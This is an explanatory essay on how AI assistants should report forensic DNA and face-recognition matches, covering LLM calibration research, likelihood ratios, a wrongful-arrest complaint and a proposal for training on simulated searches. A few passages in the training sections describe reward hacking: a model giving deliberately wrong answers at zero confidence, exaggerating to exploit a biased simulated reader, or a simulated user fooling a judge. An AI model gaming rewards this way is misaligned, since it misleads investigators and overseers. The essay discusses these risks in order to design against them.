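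Weighing evidence described in words is harder than answering a quiz, and closer to working from a police file. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models real biological hypotheses with a growing set of experimental findings. The models could often tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated in all three areas of biology tested. Unlike in the protein problems, they had to judge for themselves how strongly each finding supported the hypothesis. An AI assistant helping a detective would face the same difficulty when weighing an alibi or an unreliable witness.

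### What readers take from the answer

A model may contain useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer while generating it. Users normally don't see this probability. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

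The 301 US participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. All three models have since been replaced. The table shows how often a correct answer received more confidence than an incorrect one when the models explained their answers in their usual way. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Using the model's internal confidence | Using readers' confidence |
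|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78% | 59% |

Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. As a result, the models got only 50–63% right, and participants had no way of knowing that. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

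Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them judge whether the answers were right. In a second set of experiments, the long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, but readers of the long explanations told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers of the shortest responses. A report that adds paragraphs about how DNA testing works to a weak match could make the match seem stronger.

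Readers were less confident after "I am somewhat sure" than after "I am sure", and much less confident still after "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the responses, keeping only those in which the statement fitted the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. A detective who learns that a match is doubtful, though, can at least look for other evidence.

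*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people read a plain statement as a confident one, so an assistant that leaves out doubt can sound sure. Yet *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty.

Words of doubt are useful only if the model uses them as the reader understands them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which models translated such words into numbers much as people do, although the models' existing assumptions about the subject distorted the results. Models may be less reliable when they choose the words themselves. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and compared them with how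 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the same expressions. The models often attached much less doubt to words such as "possible" than people did. If an assistant wrote that a man was "possibly" the source, a reader might therefore put the chance well below the figure the assistant would have given.

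## What should an AI assistant say when it reports a match?

An assistant should tell the reader how many other people would probably match too, whether the source may be missing from the database, and what evidence could settle the question. It should state a probability that the matched person is the source only if it has a sound likelihood ratio, and should then show how that probability changes with the other evidence. It should not turn a similarity score alone into a probability. Forensic statisticians disagree about parts of this, including whether an expert should report a probability or even a likelihood ratio.

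### One match, five reports

In the burglary, police searched one million of the ten million possible sources and found one man with a one-in-a-million profile, which left a 10% chance that he was the source. The table gives illustrative wordings that a detective might read under five approaches.

| What to report | What the detective reads | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | The match is a million times more probable if this man is the source than if someone outside the database is. | Taking a million to one as the odds that he is the source |
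| Test results | In test searches of a database this size, exactly one person matched 37% of the time, whether or not the source was in it. | Concluding that the match means nothing |
| Probabilities for several starting points | If nothing else links him to the burglary, the chance that he is the source is 10%. If other evidence makes him 100 times as likely as the average untested person, it is 92%. | Picking whichever starting point suits the detective's theory |
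| Expected chance matches | About nine of the nine million people outside the database would match too. | Ignoring evidence that sets him apart from those nine |
| Figures with and without the pool | One person in a million has this profile. If the source is not in the database, a search of it will produce about one chance match on average. | Discounting the match twice |

Every statement in the middle column is true, so accuracy alone can't decide between them.

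### The case for reporting only the ratio

Freckelton, Gill and Nijboer (2012), in *Forensic Statistics and Justice*, describe a "strong consensus" among forensic statisticians that the expert should report a likelihood ratio. A court can accept that ratio without agreeing to use Bayes' rule, but Freckelton and his colleagues think the legal community is still far from understanding the difference. Cuellar also has the expert report only the ratio and leaves the prior odds to the judge and jury.

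But the experiments with mock jurors suggest that few people would combine the ratio with prior odds correctly, even after an explanation. Leaving out the prior odds does the most harm after a cold hit, because they are so low in that case.

The line between the two numbers is less fixed than this division of labour suggests. Mackor and Prakken discuss Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury convicted of killing her two baby sons after both died suddenly. They assume that one family in 850,000 like hers would lose two babies to unexplained natural causes, and that one mother in 1.7 million would kill two. An expert could describe the same facts in two ways.

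| Hypotheses compared | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She killed both babies, or she did not | 850,000 | 1 to 1.7 million | 1 to 2 |
| She killed both babies, or both died naturally | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The probability that she killed them is 33% either way, but an expert who reported only the ratio could choose between 850,000 and 1. Mackor and Prakken suspect, but have not tested, that the second description would mislead fewer people because it makes them compare two rare events. They also conclude that an expert who can calculate the ratio in the first row already knows something about the prior odds in the second. Similarly, with a database hit, anyone who knows the size of the pool and the rarity of the profile can say roughly how many untested people would match, without giving an opinion on alibis or witnesses.

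### Lund and Iyer's objection

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, doubt that the expert should supply even the likelihood ratio. They point out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs, so the prior odds, the ratio and the posterior odds are all that person's own. A juror who multiplies their own prior odds by an expert's ratio is using a number that may depend on assumptions the juror does not share.

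One of these assumptions is who else might have left the trace. The ratio compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect is the source with a weighted average over everyone else:

*likelihood ratio* = P(*E* | the suspect is the source) / Σ *w*ⱼ P(*E* | person *j* is the source)

Here *E* is the evidence and *w*ⱼ is person *j*'s share of the suspicion that does not fall on the suspect. If all the alternatives are unrelated strangers, the shares make no difference, and the ratio in the burglary is a million. But suppose the man who matched has an untested brother with a 1 in 100 chance of sharing his profile. A detective who gives the brother a thousandth of the remaining suspicion should use a ratio of about 91,000. The expert cannot know what share the detective has in mind.

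The ratio also depends on the statistical model. Lund and Iyer took a textbook example in which an analyst compares glass from a broken window with fragments found on a suspect. Three ways of smoothing the same survey of glass gave ratios of 196, 184 and 72. They then used a matching program to score 10,000 pairs of simulated fingerprints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. No pair from different fingers scored above 36. For a score of 37 or 38, the results put a lower limit on the ratio but no upper limit, so the figure an expert reported would depend heavily on the model. A face search has the same problem if its top candidate scores higher than any wrong pair did in testing, which can easily happen when the search makes a million comparisons and the test made only 100,000.

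Lund and Iyer still regard the likelihood ratio as a possible tool. They want an expert who reports one to show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions. For good DNA samples from very few people, they expect most listeners to accept the expert's figure.

They also want experts to show how well their methods perform in tests with known answers. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, imagine a fingerprint examiner telling a listener, Alice, that a print from a burglary came from the suspect's finger. Alice assumes that he has some ability to tell prints apart but knows nothing about his record, so she gives his statement a likelihood ratio of only 4. He then shows her these results from a real study of examiners.

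| Prints compared | "Identification" | "Inconclusive" | "Exclusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 3,663 (61.4%) | 1,856 (31.1%) | 450 (7.5%) |
| Different fingers | 6 (0.147%) | 455 (11.1%) | 3,622 (88.7%) |

Examiners were about 418 times as likely to report an identification when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. Alice lowers this ratio to 358 to allow for the limited number of tests. In another version, the examiner announces a likelihood ratio of a billion but shows no test results, and Alice treats it as a ratio of about 2. Her exact figures depend on the starting beliefs Lund and Iyer chose for her.

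Test results can also show that a word is misleading. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 1% of comparisons involving the same gun and 33.7% of those involving different guns. That is a ratio of about 1 to 33, so an "inconclusive" answer was fairly strong evidence that the guns were different. Cuellar finds Lund and Iyer's argument interesting and worth further work, but still recommends that jurors use the expert's ratio directly.

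Showing test results suits face recognition, where experts have no agreed way to calculate a ratio. But the tests have to resemble the search, because scores from random pairs of faces are a poor guide to the best score among a million strangers. The results also have to be relevant to the detective's question. The 37% in the table of five reports concerns whether the source is in the database, and a detective who applied it to the man himself would disregard nearly all the evidence.

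For rare DNA profiles, there may never be enough tests to establish how often false matches occur. Using test results alone, a laboratory would need about three million comparisons between different people, with no false matches, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

### Showing where the probability starts

A report can give the posterior probability for each of several prior probabilities and let the reader judge which prior fits. Mackor and Prakken recommend something close to this, that experts say something about the prior odds where they can, but they don't propose a table like this one for the burglary.

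| Before the match, compared with an average untested person, he was | Chance that he is the source |
|---|---|
| a hundredth as likely to be the source | 0.1% |
| equally likely | 10% |
| 10 times as likely | 53% |
| 100 times as likely | 92% |

The detective doesn't have to calculate anything, and the wide range clearly shows that the other evidence will decide the case. But a detective who already believes the man is guilty may go straight to the last row. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking what evidence would justify each row. A good alibi might justify the first row and a nearby address the third, although turning either into a number requires judgement.

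Mackor and Prakken warn that we can convert odds into a probability only if the two hypotheses cover every possibility. In the earlier face search, the top candidate had a 33% chance of being the source. A source outside the pool was equally likely, but the source could also have been someone else in the pool. Ignoring that third possibility would have put the candidate's chance at 50%.

An expected count gives the reader much of the same information in one sentence, if it is the right count. In the burglary, the right count is the nine or so people outside the database who would match. A reader told only that one chance match is expected inside the database may imagine two possible culprits, the man and one other, and put the man's chance of being the culprit at 50%.

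### Two precedents for giving both numbers

Biologists routinely see a figure that ignores the size of the database next to one that depends on it. They use a program called BLAST to search databases for genes or proteins that resemble a given sequence. For each result, the program lists a bit score, which measures how well the two sequences match, and an E-value, which is the number of matches at least that good to expect by chance. Following a theory that Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul published in 1990, the two are related by:

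*E* = *m* × *n* × 2^(−*S*)

Here *m* is the length of the sequence the biologist is looking for, *n* is the total length of the database and *S* is the bit score. Suppose the sequence has 200 letters, the database has 10 billion, and the best result has a bit score of 41. The E-value is then about 0.9. If the database doubles, the bit score stays at 41 and the E-value rises to about 1.8.

Particle physicists have a similar convention, because a random bump is likely to appear somewhere in their data if they look at enough energies. Local significance measures how surprising a bump would be at one particular energy, and global significance measures how surprising it would be anywhere in the range searched. In 2016, the ATLAS collaboration at CERN reported an excess of pairs of photons at about 750 gigaelectronvolts. Its local significance was 3.9 standard deviations, which chance would produce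 about once in 21,000 experiments. Its global significance was only 2.1, or about once in 56. When physicists collected more data later that year, the excess disappeared.

These precedents show that specialists can use both numbers without confusing them, but not that a detective could. The comparison with a criminal case is also imperfect. A gene may have many relatives in a database or none, and there may be no new particle to find, but a bloodstain has exactly one source, so ruling other people out strengthens the case against the man who matched. If the burglary database doubled in size and still produced only one match, the expected number of chance matches would double, and a detective who saw only that number would wrongly think the case had weakened.

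An assistant should therefore say which question each number answers, and may do better to leave out the number that answers the wrong one. For the burglary, it might write:

> This man's DNA matches the blood, but he is almost certainly not the only person who would match. About nine of the nine million people outside the database would match too. If nothing else connects him with the burglary, the chance that he left the blood is about 10%. If other evidence made him 100 times as likely as an average untested person to have left it, the chance would be about 92%. I suggest finding out where he was that night before treating him as the burglar.

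### How an assistant differs from an expert witness

An expert witness speaks to a jury in front of a judge and lawyers who can object. An AI assistant often answers one person who is about to act, such as a detective deciding whether to apply for a warrant. The detective has to judge how likely the suspect is to be the source, and no jury is involved yet, so the main reason for withholding a probability is weaker. A misleading answer is also more dangerous than it would be in court, because nobody cross-examines the assistant.

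Before it answers, an assistant can ask how many people's records the computer searched, how many candidates the search returned, and what else the police know about the person. In Robert Dillon's case, according to the ACLU's complaint, nothing indicates that the investigator asked how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or which algorithm had produced the list. If the detective cannot supply a figure, the assistant should say that it is missing rather than guess.

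Sometimes an assistant may have only a raw score. According to the complaint, this may be a percentage, a number between zero and 1,000, or something else, depending on the system. Without test results from similar images, an assistant has no valid way to turn that number into a likelihood ratio, and any ratio it gave would be made up. People have passed on scores they couldn't interpret. The complaint describes a 2015 case in which an analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office sent detectives Willie Allen Lynch's photograph as that of the likely culprit in a drug sale, although the algorithm had assigned low confidence to the match. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked.

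The first reader of a match report may pass it on to others. The "93% match" in Dillon's case reached the judge who signed the arrest warrant. An assistant can't control what people copy, but it can write its main finding as a sentence that is still accurate when copied alone.

### What the report should contain

Each item in the table below addresses a problem that has already misled people. The last column applies the item to Dillon's case, based on the complaint.

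| Item | Why the reader needs it | Dillon's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer compared, and the quality of the image | Poor images produce many more false alarms | A phone photograph of a screen, with the face partly in shadow and turned away |
| Size of the pool | Larger pools contain closer lookalikes | Unknown |
| All the candidates and their scores | At most one person can be the source | The sergeant allegedly gave no details of other candidates |
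| What the score does not mean | A percentage looks like a probability | "93% match" |
| Expected number of chance matches | A high score may be unsurprising in a large pool | Impossible to calculate without the pool size and a false match rate |
| Whether the source may be absent | If so, every candidate is wrong | Unknown |
| Which other evidence is independent | A lookalike can also fool a witness | The lineup was not independent, but the search for his vehicles was |
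| What to check next | The match alone can rarely settle the question | Order records and older footage, which police allegedly never obtained |

Some of these items appear in existing proposals. Lund and Iyer (2017) suggest that an expert who relies on a score should say which other sources the expert considered, what those sources scored, and how the scores compare with those from tests. Dillon's lawyers complain that the sheriff's office had no written rule requiring staff to disclose the number of candidates, all their scores and the image quality, or forbidding them to call a result a "match". The lawyers' list does not include the size of the pool.

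Image quality is easier to judge when the report gives a measurement. The complaint cites guidance from a US forensic standards body that face recognition usually works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. According to the guidance, 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. A detective learns more from "The eyes are 20 pixels apart, and the guidance recommends at least 64" than from "low quality".

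A report that gave all eight items equal space would be hard to use. The most useful order depends on what the reader is about to do. For a detective planning a photo lineup, the warning that the lineup won't independently confirm the match should come before any discussion of thresholds.

### Rewriting the "93% match"

The messages below are illustrations. They treat the allegations in the complaint as true and add no facts about the case. A poor message to the investigator might read:

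> Face recognition returned a 93% match to Robert Dwayne Dillon of Fort Myers. This result is an investigative lead only.

The warning is correct but gives the investigator no reason to doubt this particular result and nothing to do about it. The Jacksonville Beach police already had a policy with almost the same wording. So did the police in Florence, Kentucky, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit ID Tech reported on. A better message would be:

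> The search picked out Robert Dillon because his photograph resembles the man in the McDonald's, with a similarity score of 93%. This does not identify Dillon as the man or mean that there is a 93% chance that he is. The search image is a phone photograph of a screen, and the man's face is blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The sheriff's office has not said how many photographs it searched, how many candidates it found or what the others scored. The man may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. The manager says that the man is a regular customer, but Dillon lives more than 300 miles away, which counts strongly against the match. I suggest asking McDonald's for the man's order records and for footage of his earlier visits, and asking the sheriff's office for the missing figures. I advise against relying on a photo lineup to confirm the result,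 because the same resemblance could mislead a witness.

This message gives no probability because nobody has a valid likelihood ratio for the score. It also gives no expected number of chance matches. An assistant should not use the size of the FACES database to estimate one, because the amended complaint does not say that the sergeant searched that database. If the sheriff's office supplied the size of the pool searched and a false match rate for images this poor, the assistant could add how many people would probably score as highly by chance.

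If the case had gone to trial, a version for a juror might read:

> A computer search picked out Mr Dillon because his photograph looks like the man in the footage. The 93% score measures how alike the two images are, not the chance that he is the man. The manager may have chosen his photograph because of the same likeness, so her choice is not separate proof. All the other evidence matters too, including how far away he lived and the search of licence plate readers, which did not find his vehicles in the county.

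A judge would first have to decide whether the jury should hear about the search at all.

A person the search has wrongly flagged needs different information:

> A computer search picked out your photograph because it resembles a man in security footage from November 2, 2023. This does not show that you were there, and the 93% score is not the chance that you are the man. Anything that shows where you were that night could help, such as phone location records, card payments or time-stamped photographs. A lawyer can ask for the image the police used, the full list of candidates and their scores.

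The assistant would not know whether the person was innocent, so everything in this message would still be true if he were guilty. The lawyer's request may also fail. According to the complaint, Lynch never got enough information before his trial to challenge the search that had picked him out.

### Objections

Some lawyers will object to an assistant stating how likely someone is to be the source, because that is for the court to decide. Freckelton and colleagues quote an English ruling that Bayes' theorem "plunges the jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory". Reporting only a likelihood ratio would not satisfy critics who claim that these ratios also "usurp the jury's function" and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci discusses this claim in *Algorithms on Trial* and thinks it misunderstands both forensic evidence and the presumption.

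The objection is strongest in a courtroom. When an assistant helps to prepare evidence for a jury, it should leave out the probability that the defendant is the source unless the judge allows it. But a detective in the middle of an investigation will form some view of that probability anyway, and is more likely to get it right if the assistant shows the calculation and its assumptions.

Warnings may also go unread. Adding more of them could backfire, since in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said publicly that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. Yet the complaint alleges that his staff sent out Dillon's result with no warning, and that in 2026 they described another wrong candidate, Jalil Richardson, as an "85% match".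 Richardson, who had been at work 400 miles away, spent nearly three months in jail.

These cases show that a policy's warning can be left out of the message that reports a match, but they don't show what happens when the message includes a clear explanation. One reasonable response is to state the limit in the finding itself, by writing that a photograph "resembles" the man, rather than to write "match" and add a warning afterwards. Nobody has tested whether this would have changed the outcome for Dillon. The investigator already knew about the regular customer and the 300 miles, so better wording might not have been enough.

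Cautious wording can also make strong evidence look weak. Suppose the profile in the burglary were shared by one person in a billion instead of one in a million. The expected number of matching people outside the database would fall from nine to 0.009, and the chance that the man was the source would rise from 10% to 99%, even with no other evidence against him. If a fresh sample confirmed the match and he had no close relatives who might have left the blood, the report should open by saying that he is very probably the source. Repeating the warnings from the weaker case could lead the detective to stop investigating the right man.

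## How could an assistant be trained to report matches well?

Developers could train an assistant on simulated searches, where they can calculate the correct probability, and reward reports that lead readers to that probability. Each part of this method has worked in other settings, mostly with small models, but nobody appears to have combined them for match reports. Even a well-trained assistant should probably use a calculator for the arithmetic.

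### Scores that reward the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared error described earlier, is proper.

Suppose the man a search finds is the source one time in ten, as in the burglary. A reader who comes away believing 99% has a squared error of 0.98 in nine searches out of ten and almost zero in the other, an average of about 0.88. A reader who believes 10% has an error of 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, an average of 0.09. No other belief does better. If the true probability is *p* and the reader states *q*, then:

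*expected squared error* = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term is the same whatever the reader states, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Many scores that look reasonable are not proper. If developers used the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square, the reader who believed 10% would have an average error of 0.18, while one who believed 0% would have 0.10. An assistant trained with that score would learn to tell detectives that the man was certainly not the source.

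Proper rules also differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true outcome. The table shows each rule's average penalty for a wrong probability.

| True chance that he is the source | What the reader believes | Extra squared error | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.79 | 3.8 |
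| 99% | 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the reader thinks the chance that the man is not the source is one in a million, when it is really one in 100. The squared error barely reflects this mistake, which is common with rare DNA profiles. The logarithmic score reflects it better but has no upper limit, so developers usually cap it. A cap that treats everything above 99.9% as 99.9% would again hide most of the mistake.

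In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a cap of that kind when they compared five proper rules. They trained the same model with each rule on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested it on 965 others. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the logarithmic rule and 0.057 with the Brier score. With a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%, it fell only to 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

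### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

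*reward* = *correct* − (*confidence* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several passages, and removed some of them so that the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and trivia.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
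|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Simply instructing the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

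The reward has to include correctness, because a model scored only on its confidence could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen in practice and called it confidence reward hacking. It can also happen when the reward includes correctness but gives it too little weight. If Damani and colleagues had doubled the penalty, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right would have had an expected reward of −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would have received zero. With their actual formula, the honest answer's expected reward is 0.0625, and the wrong answer still receives zero.

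Match reports avoid this problem as long as the assistant doesn't choose which claim it is scored on. A search has found a particular man, and the assistant can't make it easier to judge whether he is the source. If it could choose the claim, it might report with great confidence that some other member of the pool was not the source.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence that a model states while reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it by training models to reason about several possible answers instead of settling on one. That would suit a face search, where the model has to divide the probability among the candidates, the rest of the pool and people who are not enrolled.

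These methods mostly train a model to judge its own answers. A match report is closer to the forecasts of news events that Turtel and colleagues studied.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

When developers invent the problem, they can also write a program that solves it perfectly and train the model to copy that program. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight-booking game in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). A simulated user has hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The ideal program starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each round.

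The researchers trained three small models in two ways. Some copies of each model learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Others learned from the Bayesian program, whose early recommendations were often wrong. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after five rounds. Guessing would give 33%, and the Bayesian program reached 81%.

| Model | Before training | Copied the right answers | Copied the Bayesian program |
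|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A Bayesian teacher that makes mistakes can do better than an oracle that is always right, because the oracle's answers depend on facts that nobody could infer from the evidence so far. In the burglary, an oracle would call the man "the source" in one search and "not the source" in nine others with identical evidence. A Bayesian teacher would answer 10% all ten times, which is what the assistant needs to learn.

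The skill carried over to other tasks. Gemma, trained only on flights, chose the right hotel 66% of the time, up from 37% before training, and the right product in an online shop 73% of the time, up from 54%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, based the training reward on the ideal answer. They built tasks with known correct probabilities from invented tables, weather descriptions and clinical notes. In one version of the training, a model received a higher reward the closer its stated probability was to the correct one. In another, it received a higher reward for good decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, given how bad a false alarm or a miss would be.

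Training the model on probabilities made its probabilities more accurate, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them separately. Training it on decisions improved its decisions but hardly changed its probabilities, perhaps because it had learned a shortcut. Developers who reward an assistant only for good advice about arrests might therefore get good advice with wrong probabilities. Training on a mix of the two tasks improved both.

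### Scoring what the reader believes

A correct probability is little use to a detective if the paragraph reporting it leaves the wrong impression. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore scored the reader's forecast instead of the model's. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it.

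"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B to state its confidence in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs about the same question, and a second model merged them into one. A claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs would appear in the merged version with about 90% confidence. Llama learned to write paragraphs like the merged ones, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". In the second stage, Llama wrote a new paragraph, and other models, acting as the reader, listed the answers it suggested and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithmic score of that forecast, so a statement of confidence raised the reward only if it made the reader's forecast more accurate.

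Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts, with similar or better accuracy, from this model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factually correct. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to scientific questions and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. But the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which a detective will not and should not do.

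Few researchers have taken this approach. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists five changes to the training signal, and only the one by Band and colleagues scores a reader's forecast. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead corrects the confidence wording after a model has written its answer, without retraining the model. It leaves wording for particular audiences to future work.

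### A proposal for training on simulated searches

These methods could be combined for match reports. What follows is a proposal, not a description of an existing system.

1. A program invents a search. It draws the number of possible sources, the size of the pool, the random match probability, how likely the source is to be enrolled, and other evidence such as an address or an alibi. It then picks a source at random, in line with those probabilities, and runs the search.
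2. The program calculates the correct probability that the person found is the source.
3. Another program turns the case into a realistic police file, leaving out some figures and adding irrelevant ones.
4. The assistant reads the file, asks for missing information if it wants to, and writes a report.
5. A reader who sees only the report, and perhaps some evidence of their own, states the probability that the person is the source.
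6. The assistant's reward depends on how close the reader comes to the correct probability.

The training cases must vary, because an assistant that saw only the burglary could score perfectly by writing "10%" every time. The table changes one feature of the burglary at a time, and every case has a single match. The last column shows the extra squared error if the report still leads the reader to a probability of 10%.

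| Change to the burglary | Correct probability | Extra squared error at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| 2 million possible sources instead of 10 million | 50% | 0.16 |
| 5 million people in the pool instead of 1 million | 17% | 0.004 |
| Profile shared by one person in a billion | 99% | 0.79 |
| Each person in the pool 10 times as likely to be the source as each person outside it | 53% | 0.18 |
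| An alibi 20 times less probable if he is the source | 0.6% | 0.009 |

The last row shows a weakness of the squared error. A detective would treat a 0.6% suspect very differently from a 10% suspect, but the penalty for confusing the two is tiny. The logarithmic score would help here too.

Scoring the reader against the calculated probability makes the score depend much less on luck. If developers used the outcome instead, the same good report would earn an error of 0.01 or 0.81 depending on whether the man happened to be the source. Both methods favour the same reports in the long run, but using the calculated probability should require far fewer examples.

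Outcome scoring also requires a training set that keeps the proportions of right and wrong matches that the simulated searches produce. Machine-learning developers often balance their training data so that half the examples are positive. If they did so here, the assistant would learn that a single match is correct half the time. In the earlier table of 1,000 burglaries, only 37 of the 368 single matches were right.

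The reader should sometimes know something that the assistant does not. Suppose the reader has a witness whose evidence is 100 times more probable if the man is the source than if he is not, which makes the correct probability 92%. A report that gave only "10%" would be little help, but one that mentioned the nine or so other people who would match, and showed how more evidence changes the answer, would bring the reader much closer to 92%. The reward would then be higher for reports that readers can combine with their own evidence.

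The assistant's reward cannot depend only on the reader's score. Mock jurors usually undervalue a strong match. If the simulated reader does the same, the assistant could raise its score by exaggerating, because the reader might discount the overstatement and reach the right belief. The program that generated the case can check the figures in a report, and the assistant should get no reward if it makes any false statement. Checking for a misleading selection of true statements would be harder.

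### Simulated readers are not people

Training might need hundreds of thousands of readings, too many for people to do, so a model would have to play the detective. The obvious method is to tell it to. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how well such role-playing prepares an assistant for real users. They trained one assistant with a model told to play the user and another with a model trained on what people really wrote to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the results.

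People preferred the first assistant to the untrained version 51% of the time, so they detected no improvement from the training. They preferred the second to the untrained version 58% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger model for the role-playing did not help, but using a larger model trained on real users' messages did.

One reason may be that role-playing models are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more alike than the people were, volunteered more information and objected less often when something went wrong. A simulated detective might likewise read every sentence carefully and never insist that the match proves guilt.

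Developers could train the simulated reader on probabilities that people stated after reading real match reports. The mock-juror experiments supply some of this data, but they cover few wordings and hardly any database searches, so someone would have to collect more. Another approach, described in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), is to reward a simulated user when a judging model cannot tell it from a real person. However, the simulated user may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of becoming more like a person. Band and colleagues' simulated readers made forecasts that closely matched those of people, but extracting an answer from a paragraph is easier to imitate than a detective's reaction to a suspect.

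### Priors that nobody supplied

An assistant can learn the usual features of its training cases and assume that every case has them. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest flight. An assistant trained on city burglaries might similarly assume that evidence could have come from any of ten million people, even when the crime happened on an island with 300 inhabitants.

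The reward can train an assistant to state a made-up average with confidence. Suppose half the simulated burglaries have two million possible sources and half have ten million, so the correct probabilities are 50% and 10%. If the file leaves out the number of possible sources and the assistant has to give one probability, the best-scoring answer is 30%, which is wrong in every case.

During training, the assistant could be allowed to ask for the number of possible sources and receive it, which would let it give the exact answer. When nobody knows the number, the training program could score the same report twice, once for a reader who later learns that there were two million possible sources and once for a reader who learns that there were ten million. A report that gave the probability for each population size would serve both readers, but a report of 30% would mislead them both.

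### Calibrated but useless

Band and colleagues warn that a model could be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. For example, in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, which used questions about the news, about 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. Answering 27% to every test question would have given a calibration error of about 0.015, lower than any of the trained models', but a squared error of about 0.20, worse than even the untrained model's 0.19.

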